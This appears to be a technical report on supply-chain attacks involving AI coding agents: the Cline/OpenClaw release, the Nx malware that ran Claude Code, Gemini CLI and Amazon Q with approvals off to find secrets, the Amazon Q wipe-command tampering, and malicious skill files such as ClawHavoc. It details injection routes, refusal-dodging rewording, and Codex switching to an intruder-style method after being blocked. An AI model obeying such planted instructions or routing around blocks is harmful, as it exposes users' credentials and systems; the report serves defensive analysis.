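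Other accounts differ in how firmly they link the February attack to the flaw Khan had found. Bargury's earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the January issue the confirmed point of entry. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the February publisher exploited that flaw. The AI Incident Database says the attacker "reportedly" did so, and Khan writes "presumably". Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the sorting agent, but says only that a third party used the token. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

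If the token was stolen through the hijacked sorting agent, the thief almost certainly took it before Khan's February post. Cline removed the agent half an hour after the post appeared, and the theft also required a nightly release to run with a poisoned cache. This timing rules out the popular suspicion that a reader of the post used it to steal the token. The public test copy may have helped the thief, though Aikido Security had also publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration. The thief may have passed the token to someone else, or it may have leaked in an unrelated way. The hijacked agent is still the most likely explanation, given the January attempt, the signs of a poisoned cache and the email about working credentials.

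The publisher's motive is unknown. Plate thinks the release looked more like a prank than a serious attack, and Bargury reads it as a researcher's demonstration. If it was a demonstration, it was reckless, because a release that installed nothing would have proved the same point.

### What OpenClaw can do once installed

OpenClaw is an agent framework that works as a personal assistant. According to *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and its name changed twice within four days, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. People use it to check in for flights, manage calendars, answer email and organise files. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, considers it highly attractive for such work but warns that it has limited built-in security controls.

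Once someone has set it up, OpenClaw can run commands, read the disk and use the passwords and keys available to the person who installed it. It remembers earlier sessions and can load skill files, some of which have turned out to be malicious. A background service called the gateway keeps it running after a restart, and uninstalling Cline would not remove OpenClaw. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos's security chief, McKerchar, points out that anyone who can send the agent a message effectively gets the agent's permissions.

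OpenClaw can also cause trouble for people who installed it on purpose. Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* (2026) mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety who could not stop it from deleting much of her inbox. The article also reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned organisations not to use such experimental agents on systems with sensitive data.

Microsoft (2026) advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary workstations. It recommended that companies that want to try it use a separate machine, accounts created for the purpose and non-sensitive data. Microsoft published this advice two days after the Cline release but did not mention Cline. Rizwan, by contrast, writes that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk".

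Plate found that the Cline release neither installed nor started the gateway. Likhith warned of a persistent backdoor, but his description fits a copy of OpenClaw that someone has finished setting up. Plate's finding describes this case better, because the added script only installed OpenClaw and didn't give it a model account, a task or instructions. Likhith also cites a serious flaw that let outsiders take control of the gateway, but it affected versions from before 29 January, and the script fetched the newest version.

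So most victims probably had an unused program on their disk, which explains why no further harm came to light. Plate saw no need for them to change their passwords. Cline says nobody accessed user data. Its audit compared releases and source code but did not cover users' machines, so Cline's conclusion is based on what the release contained.

No safeguard limited the attack to installing an agent. An attacker with stolen publishing rights could run any code on each machine with the permissions of whoever installed Cline. The same install script could have started the gateway and connected it to an attacker's account, or stolen passwords without using an agent. An agent could, however, give the attacker a way to keep control through a program that security tools may classify as legitimate.

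### Whether an unwanted agent counts as malware

A fake OpenClaw is the easier case, because nobody has a legitimate use for its code and a security tool can block it wherever it appears. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package Posing as OpenClaw Installer Deploys RAT, Steals macOS Credentials* (2026) describes a package that appeared in March, pretended to install OpenClaw, and asked for the user's system password. It then stole credentials and messages and gave its operator remote access. People had downloaded it 178 times by the time of the report.

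The Cline release installed the genuine OpenClaw, the same program that some owners choose to install, so examining its files can't show whether a machine's owner chose it. McKerchar writes that even for ordinary malware there is no universally accepted test that gives a definite answer.

Security companies have therefore responded in different ways. Sophos detects OpenClaw as a potentially unwanted application, a category for software that is not malicious in itself but that many organisations don't want. CrowdStrike, in *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, offers customers a tool to find and remove it across a company. Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* is a detection rule for command shells and similar tools that the agent starts, and Elastic rates its alerts as medium severity.

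Public databases focus on the Cline release. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists version 2.3.0 as malicious while repeating Cline's description of OpenClaw as non-malicious. A second OSV record, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), does not use the word "malicious" in its title. The first record's distinction is correct because installing software on people's machines without their consent is malicious whether or not the software is harmful.

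Legitimate agents often behave like intruders, which makes it hard to tell the two apart by watching what a program does. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of data from Windows machines in June. Of the hits on detection rules that blocked activity started by AI coding agents, counted by machine, 56.2 percent were for access to stored credentials and 28.8 percent were for suspicious execution. In one case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website. When Sophos's software blocked the attempt, Codex switched to another method that intruders also use. Sophos calls the data a short first look, so the percentages may well change.

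This is a particular problem now because defenders rely more on behaviour to detect intruders, many of whom no longer use malware. The Hacker News (2026) cites a CrowdStrike figure that 82 percent of the intrusions the company detected in 2025 involved no malware, with attackers using valid accounts and trusted tools instead. The article suggests loosening some of the noisier detection rules for activity from known agents. That would reduce false alarms, but if the looser rules applied to every copy of a known agent, they would also apply to one that an attacker had installed.

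A company can avoid this by limiting exemptions to a list of machines where it has approved the agent. Microsoft likewise tells investigators who find OpenClaw to confirm that the device belongs to an approved trial. The company should investigate any unapproved copy as a possible intrusion, even though OpenClaw itself is not malware. Uninstalling it isn't enough, because whatever installed it may have installed something else.

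### Cline's fixes

Rizwan's post-mortem, dated 24 February, lists the changes that Cline had made or begun. Each addresses a different point in the case.

| Weakness | Cline's change | What the change would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers could make the sorting agent run commands | Removed the agent; future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands | Entry through an issue |
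| The sorting and publishing jobs shared a cache | Jobs with publishing credentials no longer use the cache | The move from sorting to publishing |
| A long-lived npm token could publish from anywhere | npm releases now come only from the automated pipeline, without long-lived tokens | The release on 17 February |
| Staff deleted the wrong token | Staff must now check the actual credential when replacing one | Eight more days with a live token |
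| Nobody acted on Khan's report | A formal process with deadlines, still in progress in February | Weeks of exposure, including the January attempt |

The change to npm publishing would have stopped the unauthorised release even if every earlier step had still gone wrong. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from a named pipeline, which receives a short-lived token. Plate found that Cline had already set this up but had apparently also left the old publishing route open. Closing that route would have made the stolen token useless.

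Trusted publishing doesn't help much if hostile code runs inside the publishing job, because the code could then publish through the approved route and get a valid attestation. The cache change therefore matters separately. Khan also recommended publishing test releases under a different package name, with tokens that work only for that package. This would have limited the damage from a stolen test token to people who use test releases, but Rizwan's list doesn't include it.

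Someone at Cline could have read the report in the first week of January and switched off the sorting agent. This was the least technical fix, and it might have helped most, because the January attacker would have had nothing to hijack. Cline lost only a convenience when it switched the agent off in February.

pnpm's 24-hour wait would have protected users from version 2.3.0, because Cline replaced it within eight hours. Users could also have rejected the release because it lacked the usual attestation. Plate considers this practical only for packages that a developer installs directly. For the hundreds of others that come with them, he wants package managers to automatically block any new version that lacks the attestation earlier versions had.

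## The Nx case: malware that gave orders to agents already installed

Six months before the Cline release, an attacker used AI agents that the victims had installed themselves. On 26 August 2025, the attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. The install script in these versions stole passwords and keys. It also checked for three command-line agents (Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q), started any it found with approval switched off, and instructed them to search the machine for valuable files. Security companies call the attack "s1ngularity", after the names of the GitHub repositories where the stolen data appeared.

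Almost all the measured damage came from the package's ordinary credential-stealing code. The agents contributed little, although they attracted most of the attention.

### How the attacker could publish as Nx

The attacker got in through Nx's build pipeline, without hijacking an agent. According to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces Nx's security advisory, the Nx team added an automated job on 21 August that checked the titles of proposed changes. A flaw in the job let outsiders run code by putting it in a title. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) estimates that Claude Code generated the flawed job.

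Adnan Khan, who later found the flaw in Cline, pointed out the problem publicly the same evening. The team removed the job from the main branch the next day, but copies survived in older branches. The team also believed the job couldn't expose secrets because it had access to none. On 24 August the attacker used an old copy to start Nx's publishing job with an altered script that stole the npm token. As in the Cline case, an attacker could use a job with no publishing rights to compromise one that had them.

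The malicious versions of the main package were available for four hours and twelve minutes, from 6:32 p.m. Eastern time until npm removed them at 10:44 p.m. Nx's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), also gives four hours. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) gives the widely repeated figure of just over five hours, but that figure includes the time until Nx revoked the compromised account's access. Two smaller Nx packages stayed up until the next morning, for nearly twelve hours in all.

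Nx had about six million installations a week, and some victims didn't use it in their projects. Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, installed the newest version of Nx just to check the version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware. pnpm's later 24-hour wait would have covered the whole time the malicious versions were available, and npm's new default would have blocked the install script in most projects.

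Like the bad Cline release, the malicious versions lacked a provenance attestation, but package managers installed them. By the next day Nx had switched to trusted publishing, and it now also requires a person to approve each release.

### What the script stole and what the agents found

The install script, which worked only on macOS and Linux, took several steps that needed no AI model. It copied the victim's npm token, GitHub command-line token and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys). It used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and post the data there. It also altered the terminal's startup files so that each new session tried to shut down the machine.

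The agents' only job was to list the locations of promising files. The code Snyk published shows that the script itself then read each listed file and uploaded its contents. Investigators could therefore count what the agents had added.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, which collected data on more than a thousand victims, counted over 20,000 files from the agents' lists. These files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. The whole first phase exposed over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents found at most about one in twenty, if both counts cover the same victims. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although one version of the request targeted digital wallets.

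The later damage came mainly from the GitHub tokens, which the script had taken without the agents' help. On 28 August an attacker began using them to make victims' private repositories public. GitHub had taken down the first set of repositories about 31 hours earlier, but Wiz found that almost 90 percent of the stolen tokens still worked on the morning of the 28th, and almost 80 percent on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked most of them, but the second wave was already over. Revoking them when it took down the repositories would probably have prevented most of that wave.

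Many companies didn't know they had anything to revoke. The malware often left its traces in employees' personal GitHub accounts, outside the company's logs. Wiz warned over 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected. Three weeks after the Nx attack, a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud reached more npm projects using tokens that victims still hadn't replaced. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same group was probably behind both attacks.

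Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one victim, a company whose losses went far beyond leaked code. An employee opened an editor with Nx Console, and a group that Google calls UNC6426 used the stolen GitHub token to find the credentials of an automated account. Through that account, the group reached the company's systems at Amazon's cloud service and gained full administrator rights in under 72 hours. It copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company lacked a safeguard limiting the build pipeline's role, which had permission to create new administrators.

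Google Cloud says only that the malware attempted a search with the agent on that employee's machine. Mandiant goes further about a case it investigated, writing that a local AI tool helped find and steal GitHub and npm tokens. The published code doesn't support this claim for the main theft, because ordinary functions fetched both tokens. Even so, Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

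### Reconciling the counts

Wiz and GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, each analysed the stolen data.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First phase: victims | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 with at least one secret |
| First phase: secrets | Over 2,000 verified | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with an agent | About 50% | 33% |
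| Agent step produced something | About 250 cases with uploaded files | 95 of 366 systems wrote the list |
| Later phases: private repositories exposed | Over 6,700, then over 500 | 10,767 |

The first row compares users with repositories, and some users had several repositories because the malware ran more than once. GitGuardian also published its count on 28 August, before Wiz had finished its own. Even 1,700 is a minimum for the number of infected machines, because the script could upload data only with a working GitHub token. On other machines, it may have collected secrets without sending them.

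The gap in the last row is harder to explain. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) counted 5,500 repositories by 29 August, and Wiz later raised the count to 6,700, from at least 480 accounts. Wiz counted repositories that matched the attacker's naming pattern, while GitGuardian used the events GitHub records when a repository becomes public. The two methods may have caught different sets, but neither company explains the difference of 4,000, so "at least 6,700" is the safer figure.

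GitGuardian's figure of 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid, also belongs to this later phase. It counts secrets in the newly exposed repositories, not secrets the malware collected from victims' machines.

SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* gives totals of more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories, which match the sums of Wiz's figures for each phase. The account total may count some victims twice, because the attacker used tokens from the first phase to carry out the second.

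### How often the agents complied

Wiz found that the agent step often failed before a model made any decision. Half the victims had none of the three agents installed. On other machines, the user had run out of credit, the login didn't work, or Claude Code required the user's confirmation before running with approval off.

When the request did reach a model, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because by default it could work only in its own folder. In many other cases, with all three agents, the search covered only Nx's folder and returned 14 or 15 of Nx's own harmless files.

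GitGuardian found 95 lists from 366 systems, a success rate of 26 percent. Wiz's rate of under a quarter probably isn't comparable, because its 250 successful cases come from a sample of over a thousand victims, about half of which had no agent. Among the machines that had one, somewhat under half would have returned any files. Depending on which sample is more typical, between a quarter and a half of the agents produced something, and much of it was useless to the attacker.

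GitGuardian suggests that many of the other 271 systems produced no list because the agent refused, and calls this an unintended but valuable security control. At the rate Wiz measured for Claude, refusals would account for only about 90 of the 271 failures, and broken logins and folder limits may explain many of the rest. Refusals did protect some people, but Claude didn't refuse about three quarters of the requests, perhaps because developers ask agents to list files every day.

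### What an agent added to an ordinary search script

In the Friendly Fire test, hijacking the agent gave the attacker access to a machine they couldn't otherwise reach. The Nx attacker already had a script running under the developer's account, so the agent couldn't read any files that the script couldn't. The attacker also didn't need prompt injection, because the script started the agent itself, and the agent had no way to distinguish the script's request from one made by its user.

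An agent can search more flexibly than a script, which finds only what its author thought of. It can read a project's notes, work out where the team keeps its keys, and look there. The Nx attacker hardly used this ability, instead naming types of file to look for and telling the agents to list them without reading the contents, except to check that they were text. A short script could have made much the same list, with the same results every time. The attacker may have limited the task to avoid refusals, but that also removed the main reason for using an agent.

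An agent is also a program that the victim trusts. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) stresses that the attacker used the problem-solving ability of tools already on the machine. Google Cloud classes this as "living off the land", meaning that intruders use software they find instead of bringing their own. The only malware the attacker needed for the search was a paragraph of plain English, which a scanner that looks for hostile search code might miss. Security software may also tolerate an agent that goes through many files. But the install script itself still had to read the files and upload them, and when Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under his company's monitoring tool, the tool flagged the unexpected connections to GitHub.

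In exchange, the attacker lost control over the result. Wiz describes a trade-off between flexibility and consistency, since each extra condition is another way for the malware to fail. The attacker evidently noticed the problem and rewrote the request several times within a few hours. One new version claimed the search was authorised security testing, and agents cited such testing when they refused.

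The victims' permission settings gave little protection, because whoever starts an agent can choose its settings. The limits that worked were ones the attacker's script had failed to switch off, such as Gemini's restriction to its folder. A company could enforce such limits centrally, so that a program running under a developer's account can't change them. This would block the malware's use of agents but not its ordinary theft. Google Cloud advises keeping tokens in an encrypted store and using tokens that expire soon and give access only to particular repositories. These measures help against both.

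### The Amazon Q extension in July 2025

Someone had tried this before the Nx attack. In July 2025, an attacker added code to Amazon's own extension for the same editor in an attempt to give orders to the Amazon Q command-line agent. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the planted request was for commands to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

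AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the tampering to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the public project, and the build pipeline automatically included it in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July.

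Amazon distributed the code to customers, but it apparently harmed nobody. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error prevented it from calling the agent. The case therefore doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have followed the instructions.

The finding of no harm rests largely on AWS's own inspection. AWS first described only an "attempted" change that affected no users, then admitted two days later that the code had reached customers. Daily Security Review mentions researchers who dispute the claim that the code could not run. This is weak evidence against a specific technical explanation, but AWS's early wording gave outsiders a reason to be sceptical. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that the attacker contacted journalists to expose what the attacker called Amazon's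 "AI security theater".

In both cases an attacker stole an overly powerful token and used it to reach people through software they trusted. The Amazon Q code depended entirely on the agent, so one mistake made it harmless, whereas the Nx malware stole tokens even on machines without an agent. Kurmi calls Nx the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply-chain attack, which is right if we count only cases where the agents actually received the request.

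### What later malware kept and dropped

The closest successor appeared in February 2026, in an editor extension for Trivy, Aqua's security scanner. Someone published two tampered versions on OpenVSX, a marketplace that Cline also used. van der Zee and Burckhardt (2026), in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, found that the added code started local AI assistants in highly permissive modes and had them inspect the machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026) confirms that the code was meant to collect sensitive information and send it out. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the information was again meant to go to a GitHub repository.

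The Trivy attacker relied more on agents than the Nx attacker did. HEAL Security reports that the code contained instructions for five assistants and no conventional spyware. The attacker would therefore get nothing from a machine where every agent refused or failed, as at least half of the agents did in the Nx case.

Other attackers wait for the developer to start the agent. The SANDWORM_MODE campaign, described by Endor Labs, adds a hostile tool server to the victim's coding assistants, and the server reads out keys when an assistant is in use. Mini Shai-Hulud, according to Tenable, rewrites the assistants' configuration files so that the malware runs at the start of every session. An agent that the developer has started is probably logged in and working, so these attacks avoid one weakness of the Nx method.

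In April 2026, GitGuardian found that malware in the command-line program of the password manager Bitwarden looked for six AI assistants and checked whether one would respond. It then added an anti-AI manifesto to the terminal's startup files. Unlike the Nx malware, it did not ask the assistant to search for anything.

Ordinary theft remains the more productive method. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) names a campaign by TeamPCP as the dominant story of the first half of 2026. The campaign spread through hundreds of organisations and led to unauthorised access to GitHub's internal repositories. TeamPCP typically stole developers' credentials through a poisoned package and used them to reach the next victim. Google Cloud describes another npm campaign in which the attackers searched for credentials with TruffleHog, an ordinary secret scanner. Unlike an AI agent, TruffleHog needs no login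 to a model provider and can't refuse the task.

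## Skill, plugin and configuration files that carry an attacker's instructions

Someone who publishes a malicious skill file can wait for people to install the instructions themselves, whereas the Nx attacker had to start the victims' agents and give them a request. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now accept it, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Public marketplaces soon offered hundreds of thousands of skills, mostly without requiring a security review.

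### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with one required file. That file starts with a header containing the skill's name and a short description of its purpose, followed by instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and further instructions. A skill for handling PDFs, for example, might explain when to extract text and include a script that does it.

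An agent loads skills in stages to save space in its prompt. At the start of a session, the framework adds the name and description of every installed skill. The model compares each user request with those descriptions and opens the full instructions of any skill that seems relevant. It may then read other files in the skill's folder or run a script. Only the script's output enters the prompt, so the model doesn't see the source code.

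The model chooses skills by the descriptions in their headers, and a skill's author can word the description so that the model chooses that skill often. The model also receives the header in every session, even if the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who skims the header to get to the instructions may therefore miss text that the model receives more often than the instructions.

Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they approve and what they grant. Someone who installs a GIF converter skill expects it to convert images, but its instructions can direct the agent to do anything the agent's permission settings and sandbox allow. The approval lasts for all later sessions, even if the skill's author changes the files. Authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the standard doesn't require frameworks to enforce the list. Claude Code applies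 it, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it.

A code review looks for harmful operations in a skill's scripts. An attacker can keep the scripts harmless, or omit them, and put the harmful request in the skill's written instructions for the agent to carry out with its ordinary tools. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that such a skill needs no conventional exploit.

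Reading only the instructions can also miss an attack. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a GIF converter whose instructions looked ordinary, but whose script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal output to the agent. A reviewer therefore has to read both the instructions and the script, and predict how an agent will use them in response to future requests. Li and colleagues add that a reviewer can't recognise an improper instruction without knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and a one-line description rarely makes that clear.

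### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is the official skill marketplace for OpenClaw, the assistant that the unauthorised Cline release installed. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

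Koi (2026), a company that sells monitoring of software marketplaces, found the campaign by auditing all 2,857 skills then available on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed new skills. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical methods. Koi wrote its post in the agent's voice and credits the agent with first raising the concern, which may be partly showmanship, but Yomtov validated every finding himself.

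The attacker disguised some of the skills as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and tools for Google Workspace. Others had names that users might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own program. The documentation was long and looked professional, and in it the attacker asked users to install a helper program first. This program was a keystroke-recording trojan on Windows and Atomic Stealer on Macs. Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

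The main campaign therefore worked more by deceiving people than by hijacking agents. Antiy CERT compares it to ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run a command to repair or set up something. A sandbox around OpenClaw would not have protected a user who installed the helper outside it. But some of the six other malicious skills did harm when the agent used them. Two hid a backdoor in working code for searching a prediction market. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's file of keys to an outsider.

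Counts of the malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184. Koi had found 824 by 16 February, after ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, with two accounts responsible for 90 percent of them, but its search of ClawHub's history included packages the marketplace had already removed. Both investigations describe skills that the attackers uploaded themselves, not legitimate skills they took over, although Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" 1,184 skills.

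None of these figures counts victims. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still online, with a total of 14,285 downloads, but someone who downloaded the main type of malicious skill was harmed only if they also installed the helper.

ClawHub's maintainers removed skills by hand and added a reporting feature that hides a skill once three users have reported it. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, to scan every published skill. VirusTotal also has a language model read the instructions and any scripts they mention. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, attaches a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It rescans all active skills daily.

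These scans should catch a known stealer packed into a skill, but OpenClaw warns that a skill containing harmful plain-language instructions for an agent won't match a virus signature. Users who want more protection also have to choose it carefully, because the malicious skills that Koi found by mid-February included fake security scanners.

### When the hostile code arrives

Li and colleagues divide attacks on skills into seven categories and nineteen scenarios. Three of the scenarios differ mainly in when the hostile code appears, and that timing determines what can detect it.

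| How the code arrives | What a reviewer sees at installation | What can catch or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill includes a hostile script | The script | Reading or scanning it before installation; a sandbox limits the damage |
| A script uses a library that turns malicious later | A harmless script that accepts any version of the library | Locking the library to a version that someone has examined |
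| The agent fetches code when it uses the skill | An instruction to fetch something | Rejecting the instruction, or blocking connections the skill hasn't declared |

The security company SafeDep demonstrated the delayed-library attack in January 2026. Its script named a library without locking the version, so the system installed the current version each time the script ran. An attacker could publish a malicious version after the review, so no scanner could have found it before then. Li and colleagues think locking versions takes authors almost no effort. That seems right when they first write the skill, but somebody then has to update the locked version whenever the library needs a security fix.

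When an agent fetches code at run time, the attacker can serve harmless code during review and replace it afterwards. A reviewer can still object to the instruction itself, as in the 0DIN case. Objecting is harder when the skill fetches text, because many legitimate skills send the agent to online documentation.

In June 2026, researchers at Air Security used this weakness on a large scale. They wrote a skill with no malicious content and submitted it to an open-source community project, which reviewed and accepted it. They then advertised the skill on Instagram to designers and marketers. The skill sent agents to a documentation page they controlled, and once enough people had installed it, they added their instructions to that page. Li and colleagues report that this gave the researchers control of more than 26,000 agents, although every scanner had cleared the skill.

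Air Security also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about 12 percent, rely on outside instructions from sources it considers untrusted. Blocking undeclared connections would not have stopped Air Security's own attack if the skill had declared the documentation page. The remaining protection in that case is to limit what the agent can do after it has read outside text.

### How often agents obey a malicious skill

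In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues had six language models each turn the same 471 real-world harmful commands into skills that looked harmless, which produced 2,826 skills. In their example, the harmful command appears as a required preparation step before routine work. They ran the skills with two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, which they chose because staff at Transurban, an Australian toll-road company that took part in the research, could use them.

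The main measure was how often the agent tried to run the harmful command, as judged by a majority of three language models. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to run the command in about 96 percent of cases and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 percent. The results were almost the same whichever of the six models had written the skill, so an attacker would not need a particular one.

The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99 percent of runs. Most other attacks that failed did so because the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it, which gives defenders little to rely on. In 10.1 percent of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent declined because the step was unrelated to the user's task, while Gemini CLI never declined for that reason. Checking whether a step is relevant to the task could be a useful defence to develop, since an agent can notice that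 a PDF task doesn't require cloud credentials even when it can't tell that a command is malicious.

Results also depended on the attacker's aim. When the command would have sent data off the machine, Gemini CLI still complied in 95.5 percent of runs, but Qwen Code complied in only 38.5 percent.

The figure for Qwen Code is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The three judges agreed on its runs no more often than they would have by chance, and using only one judge could have changed the result by more than twenty percentage points. Yang and colleagues checked their overall method against labels from people who hadn't seen the judges' verdicts, and found strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The gap between the two agents is probably real, but the estimate of its size may be off.

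These rates apply after a developer has installed a malicious skill, and they count attempts to run a command, which a sandbox might still contain. They also cover only two agents, neither of them Claude Code or Codex. Even the lower rate is a strong reason for a company not to let staff install skills freely.

### Files that an agent reads at every start

An agent opens a skill's full instructions only some of the time, but it reads some other files every time it starts. Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, contain standing guidance in plain language about how to work on a project. Configuration files control the framework, including which tools it connects to and which actions it approves. An attacker who changes an instruction file still needs the model to follow the new text, but a change to a configuration file may take effect without the model because the framework applies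 the settings itself.

In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed flaws of the latter type in Claude Code. Li and colleagues explain that a stranger's project could contain settings that made the program run commands as it started, before asking the user whether to trust the project. The settings could also approve outside tool servers automatically. A developer who opened such a project only to look at it could have lost control of the machine before giving the agent a task. Another flaw let a project redirect the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to an attacker's server.

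Anthropic has patched these flaws. Any vendor can add the missing safeguard, a confirmation before the program applies settings from someone else's project.

Confirming trust when a project opens doesn't help if an attacker changes the files later. A malicious skill that can write to the disk can add its own guidance to an instruction file, and the agent can't distinguish that entry from one its user wrote. The added guidance remains after the user deletes the skill. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware persisted in a similar way. Anyone who removes a malicious skill or package should also compare these files with a known good copy.

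Li and colleagues recommend monitoring the files for unexpected changes, or making them read-only until the user confirms an edit. They argue that no legitimate skill needs to change an agent's standing instructions without the user's knowledge. Confirmation would probably work best for configuration files, which change less often than instruction files. Developers revise instruction files as a project develops, and people who see the same request every day are likely to approve it without reading it.

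### Plugin4Shell

A plugin is an add-on for a coding agent and can include skills. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* discusses plugins with skills for managing a project's libraries. A malicious plugin of this kind could influence which code the agent installs in every later update, including the library job described earlier.

A user can pin a plugin, which means telling the agent to use one exact version of the plugin's code, and then examine that version and expect it not to change. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that a flaw of the same name let whoever controlled a plugin's code repository make Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI fetch different code while the pin still appeared to be in place. *2 Shell 2 Furious*, a timeline of similarly named flaws, dates Plugin4Shell to 17 September 2026 and links to a post by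 Air Security.

An attacker needed control of a plugin's repository to exploit the flaw. Pinning a plugin to a fixed version is supposed to protect users in that situation, when a maintainer turns hostile or has their account stolen, but the agents did not reliably enforce the version the user had chosen. A framework should check the downloaded code itself against the pinned version before loading it.

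### What signing, pinning and marketplace review can assure

A digital signature shows which key signed a package and that nobody has changed the package since. If a marketplace also ties each name to a verified publisher, signing makes it much harder to pass off a malicious skill as somebody else's. This combination would have made ClawHavoc's lookalike names less useful, though the attackers could still have published wallet trackers under their own accounts. A signature can't show that the signer is honest or that the instructions are safe.

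A digital signature also covers only what the publisher signed, not the skills, plugins or web pages that an agent may load afterwards. Chandran and Kavitha, of the security company CyberProof, describe a real incident in which a legitimate, signed coding agent delivered and ran an attack that stole credentials.

Pinning prevents a skill's files from changing, provided the framework enforces it. It doesn't make a malicious version safe, and it has to cover the skill's libraries as well as its own files. In Air Security's June test, pinning the skill would not have stopped the attack, because only the documentation page changed. Li and colleagues propose tying the user's approval to a fingerprint of the skill's contents, so that any change requires a new approval. Because constant requests would annoy users, they suggest asking only after larger changes. But Schmotz and colleagues redirected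 an agent with only three lines of text, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger.

Marketplace review is the only one of these measures that examines what a skill does, but how well it works is still unclear. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub at the end of May. The scanners were VirusTotal; a program that searches for suspicious patterns in code and text; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

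Part of the reason is that the scanners look for different things. A language model makes ClawHub's final verdict from the scanners' results and other information. It classified 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged about three quarters of the skills classified as suspicious. A marketplace that relied on only one of these scanners would miss much of what the others find. Koc and colleagues had no published human labels to compare with the verdicts, so the disagreement doesn't show which scanner was right in a given case.

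The suspicious verdict applied to 25,504 skills, or 38 percent of the total. Users who see a warning on more than a third of the skills they browse will probably learn to ignore it. Blocking all of these skills would also be a poor solution, because many have broad powers and a legitimate use. At the time of the study, signing was only a proposal for ClawHub.

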